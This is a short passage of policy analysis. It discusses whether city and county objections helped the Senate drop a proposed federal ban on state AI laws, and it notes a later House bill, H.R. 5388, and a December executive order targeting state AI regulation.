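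Local objections may still have had some effect. City and county groups could have reinforced the governors' message in private, and a senator who heard the same complaint from a governor and a mayor may have taken it more seriously. But the Senate would probably have removed the ban without local opposition, because so many of the ban's other opponents had more influence.

Supporters of a federal ban tried again in September 2025, when a House member introduced H.R. 5388, which would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* lists the bill's last action as a referral to committees that December, the same month Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws.
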